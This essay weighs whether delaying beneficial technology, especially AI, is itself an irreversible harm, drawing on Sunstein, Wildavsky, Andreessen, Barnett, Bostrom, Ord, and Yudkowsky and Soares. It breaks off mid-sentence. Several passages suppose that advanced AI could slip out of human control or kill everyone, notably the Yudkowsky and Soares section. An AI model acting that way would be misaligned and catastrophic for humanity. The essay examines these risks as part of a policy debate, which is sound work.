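# Whether delaying beneficial technology is itself an irreversible harm

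## What it means to say that a delay cannot be undone

Governments often hold back a new technology until they know more about its dangers. Drug regulators require trials before a medicine goes on sale, some countries ban the growing of genetically modified crops, and since 2023 a number of researchers have called for a pause in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Defenders of caution usually argue that some harms are irreversible and worth some sacrifice to avoid. Their opponents answer that delay also does irreversible harm, since people who die waiting for a useful technology cannot be brought back. Much of the dispute depends on what "irreversible" means.

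Suppose a new therapy would save 100,000 lives a year. It could reach patients in January 2030, but a regulator wants another year of data, so it reaches them in January 2031. The 100,000 people it would have saved in 2030 die, and nothing done later can bring them back. But from 2031 on, the therapy saves everyone it would have saved in those years without the delay.

By the end of 2039 the therapy has saved 900,000 people, where without the delay it would have saved a million. By the end of 2129 the totals are 9.9 million and 10 million. The gap is 100,000 on both dates: it never closes and it never widens. In general, if a therapy saves *r* lives a year and arrives *d* years late, the delay costs *r* × *d* lives, however far ahead one looks. If the therapy never arrives at all, the gap after *T* years is *r* × *T*, and it keeps growing for as long as there are patients. (The example is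 tidier than life. It assumes that the therapy works, which the regulator cannot know beforehand, and that the extra year of data neither improves it nor exposes a fault.)

### Three senses of "irreversible"

In a trivial sense every delay is irreversible, because every event is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets this sense aside early in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he points out, never gets the afternoon back, and if an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, the oil is not available when it otherwise would have been. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it, and any act does if described narrowly enough. The therapy's late arrival is irreversible in this sense, but its early arrival would have been too, so this kind of irreversibility gives no reason to prefer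 one over the other.

An *irrecoverable loss* is, more narrowly, a loss that later gains cannot return to the person who bore it. The owners of the oil project may well recover their money, with interest, once the wells open, but the patients of 2030 recover nothing. Sunstein makes the same point about air pollution that kills 200 people a year. A loss can also be irrecoverable when some repair is possible but falls short. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, includes this condition in the meaning of "irreparable". For example, a patient who goes blind while waiting for a drug that can prevent blindness but not reverse it may later receive a pension and a guide dog, but these do not restore the patient's sight.

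Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a real case close to the invented one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that he lost his father to an illness for which a cure came only a few years later. Other patients now benefit from the cure, but for his father the effect of the delay was permanent.

A *loss of options* is a change that permanently removes choices a society would otherwise still have. If a company fells an ancient forest, no later generation can decide to keep it, even if felling it killed no one. The year's delay to the therapy kills 100,000 people but removes no choice from later generations, because society can do everything with the therapy in 2031 that it could have done in 2030.

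Sunstein divides irreversible harm slightly differently, into two conceptions. One concerns options, and the other concerns unique things that no quantity of something else can replace. People who mourn an extinct species, for example, do not think that a sum of money would make up for it. The second conception also applies to deaths. The patients saved in 2031 do not cancel the loss of those who died in 2030, because they are different people.

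Other writers classify the senses of irreversibility differently. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened 996 scientific articles and found 91 in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantive role. About three quarters of those gave no definition, but the reviewers still identified two usages. Some researchers call a change irreversible if it cannot be reversed on a timescale that matters to people, even if it might reverse over a longer one. Others mean that no reversal is possible at all, as with extinction.

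Whether a delay counts as irreversible can depend on the timescale used, and a person's timescale is much shorter than a society's. If a therapy arrives thirty years late, society still gets it eventually, but a seventy-year-old who needs it now never will. Much of the disagreement about whether delay is irreversible arises because one side is thinking of the patient and the other of society.

### Where extinction differs from delay

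Extinction is both an irrecoverable loss and a loss of options, because everyone alive dies and nobody remains to choose anything. An ordinary delay is an irrecoverable loss but not a loss of options, however many people die because of it, unless it becomes permanent. The table applies these two senses to the cases so far and to a worldwide dictatorship.

| Event | Irrecoverable loss to particular people | Loss of options for everyone later |
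|---|---|---|
| An oil project starts five years late | Little that money cannot make good | No |
| A company fells an ancient forest | Perhaps none | Yes, as regards that forest |
| The therapy arrives a year late | Yes, 100,000 deaths | No |
| The therapy never arrives | Yes, 100,000 deaths in every year | Yes, as regards that therapy |
| A dictatorship rules the whole world for good | Yes, to those who live under it | Yes, nearly all |
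| Humanity goes extinct | Yes, to everyone alive | Yes, all |

The last two rows are examples of an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys ways to make this definition precise. She notes that extinction must be premature to count, because the universe will not support life for ever. She also lists outcomes without extinction that count, such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild a technological civilisation.

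Permanence is a matter of degree. Some philosophers have considered measuring humanity's potential by the best future that is still possible, so that a catastrophe is whatever rules out the best futures. Greaves objects with the example of a dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Strictly speaking, no future has become impossible, yet it would be odd to deny that this is a catastrophe. She concludes that the test should be how much probability has shifted from much better futures to much worse ones. Similarly, a parliament can in principle repeal any ban on a technology, so whether a ban removes an option depends on how likely repeal is.

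### Costs, hazards and whose interests count

The *cost of delay* is the lives, health and income that people lose because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. For the therapy, it is 100,000 lives, or two million years of life if each patient would have lived another twenty years. Years of life are often the better measure, since a therapy only postpones death.

How much a person loses by waiting depends on a *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that a death (or a catastrophe) happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out an example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. When a hazard stays constant, the expected time until the event is one divided by the hazard, so a person who kept that rate for life could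 expect to live roughly 1,400 more years (1 ÷ 0.0007). A gravely ill person with a hazard of 10% a year can expect ten more years. A year's delay to a therapy therefore lowers the ill person's chance of living to see it by one in ten, and the healthy twenty-year-old's by about one in 1,400.

The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes as to patients. If the risk of a civilisation-ending war were 0.1% a year, the chance of such a war within a century would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Small annual risks accumulate over time, so the length of a delay can matter for catastrophes too.

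We must also decide whose losses to count. On a *person-affecting view*, we judge an outcome by how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, we also count people who will exist only if we choose one way. Suppose everybody died painlessly tonight. On a person-affecting view, the loss is the years that the present population would still have had. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put this at an average of forty years for each of the six billion people then living, which he called a large disaster "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. On an impersonal view, the loss also includes the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born for as long as humanity might have lasted, which could be many times more people.

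The phrase "will exist whatever we choose" covers very few of the people of the next century because, as Bostrom observes, any act with large effects on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and so which people are born. In practice, the person-affecting view counts only the interests of people already alive and children already conceived. Both views count the 100,000 patients in full. They differ on how bad extinction would be, and Greaves notes that it is not even clear what a person-affecting theory implies about this.

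### The precautionary argument and the reply

The best-known wording of the precautionary argument is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states are not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The reasoning is that proof of a danger often comes only after the harm has begun. That is too late if the harm can't be repaired, so irreversible harms justify acting before there is proof, while a government can wait for proof of harms it can repair. Sunstein sums up the attitude as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn", and connects it with the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives, which economists call quasi-option value.

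Some laws include versions of this idea. San Francisco's precautionary ordinance covers damage to people as well as to nature, and the National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. But a harm must be serious as well as irreversible to justify special precautions. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody proposes such precautions against it.

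In Principle 11, the drafters at Rio also accepted that environmental standards suited to some countries could impose unwarranted economic and social costs on others, particularly developing countries. They did not describe these costs of caution as irreversible, and opponents of precaution use that omission in their arguments.

Critics of delay argue that the deaths of people waiting for a technology are as irreversible as the losses that caution is meant to prevent, so irreversibility is a reason against delay as well as against haste.

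Sunstein had made a similar argument, starting from sunk costs, and concluded that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A firm cannot recover the capital it puts into pollution controls, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which has its own irreversible dangers.

Three positions follow. The first holds that slowing technology kills people, that those who die during the delay are real and countable, and that anyone who asks for a delay is accountable for their deaths. The second holds that avoiding extinction outweighs any delay, because a late benefit usually still arrives, whereas extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI ends the chance of all later benefits. The third agrees that survival comes first but doubts that delay helps, because a society that stops at its present level of technology stays exposed to the dangers of that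 level.

Bostrom has drawn different conclusions about speed from different ethical views. In 2003 he argued that someone who takes an impersonal view should put safety far above speed. His 2026 paper adopts a person-affecting view and favours developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) fairly soon, even at considerable risk.

The argument is now most pressing for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's great benefits. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that a pause in AI research should begin as soon as possible.

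The disagreement between the three positions comes down to these questions:

- What does decision theory advise when acting and waiting are both irreversible?
- How many lives did past delays to medicines, vaccines and crops cost?
- Does a delay leave income and technology lower but growing as fast as before (a level effect), or does it slow their growth for good (a growth effect)?
- Have societies made up the years of growth and research that they lost?
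- How often does a temporary halt become permanent?
- How high a risk of extinction could the benefits of a technology justify?
- If delay makes a technology safer, how long is it worth waiting?

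## The case that slowing technology kills people

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society that refuses dangerous technologies keeps the dangers it already has and goes without the protection the new technologies would have given. He had drugs, vaccines, pesticides and nuclear power in mind. In his view, a forgone benefit is itself a danger, so a regulator who counts only the harm a new product might do leaves out the harm of going without it.

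*Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market advocacy group the Competitive Enterprise Institute, retells one of his examples, jogging. Running strains the heart and kills a few runners, but joggers are less likely to die of heart disease than people who don't exercise. A doctor who looked only at deaths during runs would advise patients not to jog, and more of them would die.

*Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, later summarised Wildavsky's theory of how societies become safer. A strategy of anticipation tries to identify harms beforehand and block them. The regulator must know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse, which is often more than anyone can know. A strategy of resilience lets people try new things, learn from what goes wrong and recover. It relies on wealth, knowledge and organisation, which help even against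 dangers that nobody foresaw. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy and that regulators neglect it because they fear regret, according to *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book. Everyone can see the victims of a drug that kills people, but nobody can identify the people a blocked drug would have saved.

Wealth also matters to the argument because richer people live longer. The Wildavskys write that "a little richer is a lot safer" and cite a calculation by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If so, a regulation that makes people poorer could cause deaths even if it removes a hazard. But the comparison is less striking than it sounds, because removing workplace hazards could never have reduced the man's risk much. By the Wildavskys'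 own table, manufacturing work kills about 3 workers in 100,000 a year, while the death rate from all causes in the whole US population is 840 per 100,000. Some of the link between income and health also exists because healthy people earn more.

Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, defended his earlier thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He argued that accidents only show that risk is a part of life. But in *Searching for Safety*, he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. This exception is important for AI, because people can learn from an error only if they survive it.

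### From forgone benefits to "murder"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He says AI can save lives "if we let it", and that today's medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He expects AI to fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. In his view, it is "a form of murder" when people die who could have been saved by "the AI that was prevented from existing".

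Andreessen's word is "deceleration", though some readers have taken him to mean regulation. The technology site 404 Media, for example, ran the story under a headline about AI *regulation* being murder. Deceleration would include a company that slowed down voluntarily, but not a safety test that developers could pass without losing time. Andreessen also does not say who he thinks is committing the murder.

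Andreessen doesn't estimate the number of deaths, but he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, and the rest goes to society. If that holds for AI, the public would lose far more from a delay than investors would.

A writer for Fortune (2023) objected that hardly anyone wants to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. Accelerationists (people who want technology to develop faster) reply to the first point that medical progress depends on much more than medical research. A larger research budget in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because these needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. They argue that general-purpose AI will likewise save more lives than specialised medical AI, and that general-purpose AI is what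 advocates of a slowdown want to slow. They conclude that a slowdown would lead to deaths even if a government exempted medicine.

### Barnett's argument from living people

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes a more careful version of this argument. He sets aside the far future, which he thinks nobody can predict, and bases it on the people alive today. They would gain from faster medical progress and greater prosperity, and many of them will die if these come late.

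Barnett points out that people who fear AI are committed to thinking it could be very useful. Nearly every account of how AI might kill everyone assumes that it will be extraordinarily capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a ban on superintelligence, has described AI systems that quickly learn to build molecular machines as sophisticated as living things. Barnett replies that such machines could also cure ageing.

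But Barnett does not oppose every delay. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he believes nearly a billion people would die who might otherwise have been saved. He sides with the accelerationists because he thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and corrected it, which is the same process of trial and error that Wildavsky described. Barnett adds that caution is not a neutral default, since a government can impose it on a whole society only by restricting what people may do.

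### The opponents of a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government for the means to slow AI down if that becomes necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September, the opponents of pacing included Ravi Kumar, head of the technology services company Cognizant, who wrote *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) for TIME.

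Some opponents of a slowdown give reasons other than lost lives. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes President Trump's objection that a slowdown would help China catch up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but he is more open to pacing, meaning choosing how fast development goes. Accelerationists are divided too. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If that is right, a slower pace may not delay the benefits.

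In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists three standard objections to a full pause: that nobody could coordinate one, that AI's potential is too great to give up, and that AI has too little potential to need one. The second is the argument that delay kills people, and it is hard to reconcile with the third. People who expect too little of AI to fear it should also expect it to produce fewer cures, so they should expect fewer deaths from a delay. Mowshowitz thinks many opponents of the letter expect much slower progress than its signatories do.

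### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every year many people die of causes that better technology could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would bring some of this technology sooner than research without it.
3. If governments or companies slow AI down, the technology arrives later, and people die in the meantime whom it would have saved.
4. Those deaths matter as much as any that AI might cause, and they are just as irreversible.
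5. A slowdown would not prevent enough harm to make up for them.
6. Therefore governments and companies should not slow AI down, and anyone who persuades them to do so is responsible for the deaths.

The main dispute is over how much harm a slowdown would prevent (premise 5); few people would deny that the deaths matter. Barnett's remark about a ten-point reduction shows that he would change sides if the estimate changed enough. The conclusion also adds a claim about responsibility that does not follow from a count of deaths. But the strength of the case depends first on how much harm delay causes.

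### How many deaths would a delay cause?

Accelerationists often start from the number of people who die each day. Bostrom puts it at 170,000, from "disease, aging, and other tragedies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will soon die without treatment and is considering an operation that may also be fatal.

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. A one-year pause would kill 62 million people only if AI prevented every death in the world from the day it arrived. If the delayed technology would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6.2 million deaths, and even if it would have prevented only a hundredth, about 620,000. In the earlier formula for the lives lost to a delay, *r* × *d*, the lives saved per year (*r*) are therefore about 62 million × *f*, where *f* is the share of deaths that the technology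 would prevent once it is in full use. Nobody knows *f*, and people who quote the daily death toll as the number of lives lost for each day of a pause are in effect assuming that *f* equals one.

Clinical trials and gradual adoption change when the deaths caused by a delay occur. Suppose AI discovers a set of treatments in 2030 that could eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths. Trials take eight years, and hospitals then adopt the treatments over ten years, preventing 1% of deaths by 2039, 2% by 2040, and so on up to 10% by 2048. If a pause moves the discovery to 2031, the people who die during the pause would have died anyway, because the treatments would not have reached patients until 2038. The additional deaths come later, when adoption runs a year behind for about ten years. In each of those years, about 1% of the world's deaths, or 620,000, are deaths that the treatments would have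 prevented without the pause. Over the ten years, the total is again 6.2 million.

So slow trials and roll-out do not by themselves reduce the number of deaths a delay causes. They move those deaths further into the future, but that gives other medical research time to find treatments. If research without AI would have prevented half of those deaths by the 2040s, the pause causes 3.1 million deaths instead of 6.2 million. Tuberculosis shows how large this effect can be. In the figures that Wildavsky and Wildavsky reproduce, the US death rate from the disease fell from about 185 per 100,000 in 1900–04 to 33 in 1945–49, when effective drugs were only beginning to reach patients. An estimate made in 1900 of the deaths from a later delay to those drugs would have been more than five times too high if it had used the death rate at the time.

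A delay in discovery can also be longer than the resulting delay for patients. If a lack of trained staff or factories kept hospitals from delivering the treatments before 2042, a discovery made in 2031 might reach patients just as soon as one made in 2030. But very capable AI might speed up the trials and build the factories too, in which case delaying the AI by a year would delay treatment by the full year.

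People saved from one disease remain exposed to others. Between 1900–04 and 2003, the US death rate from pneumonia and influenza fell from 184 to 22 per 100,000, while the cancer death rate rose from 68 to 191. The Wildavskys explain that cancer is largely a disease of old age, and that people used to die before they could get it. A cure for a single disease may therefore add only a few years to an old person's life. A treatment for ageing itself would add many more, which is why accelerationists who expect superintelligence to produce one estimate such large benefits.

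At the present rate, about 620 million people die in a decade from all causes, so Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths from a ten-year delay would be too high even if AI prevented every death from the first day. Annual deaths will rise as the world's population ages, but they would have to average almost 100 million over the decade to reach his figure.

The correction also affects Barnett's conclusion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of the eight billion people now alive, or 80 million. A ten-year delay loses more lives than that only if AI would prevent more than about 13% of the 620 million deaths expected in that time. If AI would prevent a tenth of them, the delay loses 62 million lives, and the trade he rejects is slightly better than not waiting. This counts lives, not years of life. If the people AI saved went on to live for centuries,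 as Bostrom's models allow, the comparison would favour speed again.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, says in a comment Mowshowitz quotes that most signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Even this would lead to more deaths than the fastest possible development, but it might delay the benefits by months rather than the decades a long pause would.

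### Killing or failing to save

Andreessen calls these deaths murder, which is a stronger claim than saying that delay does harm. Murder is intentional, and people who want to slow AI do not want anyone to die. Their defenders agree that the patients' deaths are bad but attribute them to disease. Patients can sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered a cure, or an agency that rejected her grant application. The factory injured them, while the scientist and the agency only failed to help, and patients have no right to an invention that nobody has made yet (except perhaps where public money has already paid for the work).

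Whether we say a pause harms people or fails to help them matters because most of us think harming people requires a stronger justification. Supporters of a pause have a great deal to prove if it harms billions of people, but if it fails to save lives, they need to show only that it prevents something worse.

Accelerationists reply that a pause differs from a scientist's retirement because governments would impose it by force. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and her patient dies of the disease, most people would say that the gunman harmed the patient. They argue that a government harms patients in the same way when it forbids researchers to develop a cure.

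But force does not seem to make the difference. A surgeon who walks out during an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone to do anything. A government that forces a scientist to retire wrongs her, but it is much less clear that it harms every patient she might one day have cured. The surgeon's patient differs from these patients because the help already exists and he has a claim to it.

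If that is right, the comparison with the gunman fits some delays better than others. It fits quite well when trials have already shown that a drug works and a regulator keeps it from patients whose doctors would prescribe it today. It fits much less well when a government slows AI research that might, years later, lead to cures nobody can yet describe. The surgeon's operation also endangers only the patient, who has agreed to it. If it had some chance of killing everyone in the hospital, we would judge the person who stopped it differently.

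Accelerationists can accept that killing differs from failing to save and still say that the difference should not decide policy. It may help a court decide whom to punish, they argue, but a government setting policy for millions of people needs to know how many will die under each option. The government cannot avoid the choice by doing nothing, since some people may die if it allows the research and others may die if it stops the research. Calling a death a forgone benefit does not help the patient who dies before the cure arrives. Health services already reason this way when they decide which treatments to pay for, and it would be odd to ignore such deaths because a rule about AI caused the wait.

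This is a good answer, and it shows that deaths from delay should count fully, but it does not justify the word "murder". If only the number of deaths matters, a government that slows AI is no worse than one that refuses to fund a research programme that would have saved as many people. By the same reasoning, the deaths that AI itself might cause should also count fully, including those of people alive today. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, sees the race towards superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of living to 65, and calls accelerationism in present circumstances "abhorrent".

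## The case that avoiding extinction outweighs any delay

If deaths from delay count fully, the more good a technology would do, the worse it is to hold it back. Bostrom begins *Astronomical Waste* with this thought and takes it much further than Andreessen or Barnett do. He counts the people who could have lived if humanity had settled space sooner, and concludes that each second of delay prevents more than ten trillion lives. He then argues that anyone who counts those lives should care far more about safety than speed. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

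### What one second of delay costs

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, and until one does, those possible lives are lost. Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to have about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about three billion seconds, so if each person lives for a century, each second of delay prevents over 10¹³ lives.

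His higher estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He adopts a published estimate that machines powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then support 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸, so each second of delay would lose roughly 10²⁹ potential lives.

None of these people exist, and on a person-affecting view nobody loses anything if they never do. Bostrom is writing here for people who take an impersonal view, above all utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. He assumes that the lives would be worth living, and that each counts the same no matter how many others there are or when it is lived. He thinks his conclusion would still hold if we relaxed these assumptions somewhat. If he is right, bringing the settlement of space forward by one second would do more good than almost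 any charity.

### Why the same numbers favour safety

A delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during it, while extinction loses all future lives. Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

If the future would last *T* years at full value, a delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d* ÷ *T* of that value. If the delay also raises humanity's chance of having that future by Δ*p*, it gains roughly the fraction Δ*p*. The loss and gain are equal when *d* = Δ*p* × *T*. For a billion-year future and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, the break-even delay is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million years. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" fits a future of more than a billion years.

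The calculation no longer depends on the number of lives per second, only on the length of the future. Someone who finds 10²⁹ lives per second absurd can therefore still accept the conclusion.

| Length of the future at full value | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |

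Barnett rejects a ten-year delay that would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If humanity has a thousand good years ahead of it, that trade breaks even, because one percent of a thousand years is ten years.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, reaches a similar result without estimating populations. He draws the value of human life at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. If all progress happens a year earlier but humanity's end date doesn't change, the curve shifts a year to the left, which replaces one year at today's level with an extra year at the final level. That gain is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. But the gain from lowering the risk of extinction grows with the length of the future, because the whole area is at stake.

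Ord calculates that, for a species that lasts a million years, a year's progress is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the dangers of our time. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Advancing everything by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

The argument is weaker if we discount the future. At a steady 1% a year, an endless future is worth the same as 100 undiscounted years, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only one year. Ord refuses to discount well-being merely because it comes later, and cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when someone else received a benefit.

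A constant risk of extinction has the same effect as discounting. If humanity always faced a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, it could expect to last only a thousand years, however long the stars burned. The very long delays in the table therefore make sense only if our descendants can reduce the risk to almost nothing. Ord (2021) suggests in *The Edges of Our Universe* that they might, because settlements around many stars could survive disasters that destroyed any one of them.

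Bostrom's calculation gives the value of a given reduction in risk, but someone still has to show that delay would bring it about. The calculation also does not favour waiting for ever, because a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe, as bad on Bostrom's view as the extinction it was meant to prevent. He would have to oppose a ten-year halt that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but had a 2% chance of becoming permanent.

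### The galaxies that pass out of reach

Delay does permanently destroy one part of the cosmic future. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a signal sent from Earth today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and Ord estimates that about three of them pass out of reach each year. No later generation will be able to visit or affect them. Unlike a delay in medicine, then, a late start in space removes options.

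Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but Ord puts the annual loss at only about one part in five billion. If humanity waited a million years before setting out, it would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies it can reach now. It would lose 1% after 50 million years and about 20% after a billion. It would take some 150 billion years for our descendants to be confined to the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together. The percentages are much the same for any spacecraft that travels at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord notes some evidence against it.

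Extinction would lose the same galaxies as a delay, along with all the others. An extra one-in-five-billion risk of extinction loses four galaxies on average, roughly as many as a year's delay. This comparison holds even if it is wrong to call the loss from delay small because many other galaxies remain. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste". A year's wait would make up for the loss if it improved our chance of survival by one part in five billion, or if it made spacecraft faster by the same proportion.

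### When only existing people count

With eight billion people alive, a one-in-five-billion reduction in the risk of extinction saves fewer than two lives on average. Delaying a powerful medical technology by a year could cause hundreds of thousands of deaths, or millions. Someone who cares only about how much of the universe humanity eventually settles would accept those deaths in exchange for that reduction in risk. Many people will find this hard to believe, which explains why opponents of delay want to limit the argument to people who already exist.

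In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asks what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, extinction is one very large disaster among others, and he finds no easy answer to which of them the utilitarian should work on.

But he thinks some people alive today might live to see it. Researchers might learn to stop ageing, and technological forecasts have been wrong so often that he considers it unwarranted to put the chance below, say, 1%. Survivors could then live for perhaps billions of years with much greater abilities. Extra money does little for someone who is already rich, but he sees no clear reason why extra life and abilities should lose their value in the same way. If they don't, even a 1% chance of such a life is worth an enormous amount to a person alive now.

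On this view, the people alive today must survive, not just humanity. They could miss the benefits if a catastrophe kills everyone or if they die of old age first. Safety reduces the first risk and speed reduces the second, so Bostrom says a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety and speed, and should put more emphasis on speed.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's eight billion. If a technology would save everyone who lived to see it, a year's delay lowers the average person's chance of being saved by about 0.8 percentage points. To be worthwhile, the delay has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about the same amount. That reduction is about 40 million times the one needed to make up for the galaxies lost in a year's delay.

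The case for speed relies on a small chance of an almost unlimited benefit, so anyone who distrusts such bets in the argument for future people has reason to distrust this one too. Bostrom himself, introducing his 2026 paper on existing people, warns that deciding what is best overall would require considering other important factors.

### If AI would kill the same people

Another argument for delay doesn't depend on future people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online companion, considers the objection that people will die if superintelligence comes late. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would be true, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people".

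They are right that we should attribute a death to delay only if the patient would otherwise have lived. If rushed AI has a probability *q* of killing everyone, we should multiply the deaths from delay by 1 − *q*. Suppose that AI, if it went well, would prevent 6.2 million deaths in a year. For someone who thinks it has a 95% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would cause 310,000 deaths on average. If the chance is 10%, the delay would cause about 5.6 million.

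So delay is free only if disaster is certain. But it can be worthwhile at much lower risks. At a 10% risk, a year's delay that lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million of the people now alive, on average, which is more than the 5.6 million it costs. (As before, counting years of life instead of lives would favour speed more.)

Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since without new medicine we will all die anyway, most of us within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares would think it a great tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but they call the choice between now and never a false one. That is probably true for humanity as a whole, but an eighty-year-old may not live to benefit from a delayed superintelligence unless something else can keep her alive.

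They suggest several things that might. Medical research can go on without superintelligence, and they have high hopes for gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Narrow AI, built for particular scientific tasks, can speed it up. People who die in the meantime can have their brains preserved, in the hope that doctors can later revive them.

If brain preservation worked, people who died during the delay could be revived later. But nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, and hardly anyone who dies today has theirs preserved, so brain preservation cannot now make up for many of the deaths from a delay. Research and narrow AI are better prospects, though Barnett expects much less from them than from general-purpose AI, and thinks developers cannot remove the danger of general-purpose AI without making it less useful.

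Yudkowsky and Soares also object that nobody has asked the sick or their families whether a chance of a cure is worth putting the families in danger.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI, writes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026) that she hopes AI capable of rapid medical progress comes late, even though it might protect her from cancer. Amodei, who mentored her early in her career, has since predicted that such AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%. Pierson, now 35, learned at 20 that she has a mutation that causes a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A carrier's risk of breast cancer by 40 is one in four, and her mother, who has the same mutation, got breast cancer at 45. Surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries a few weeks before she wrote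 the essay.

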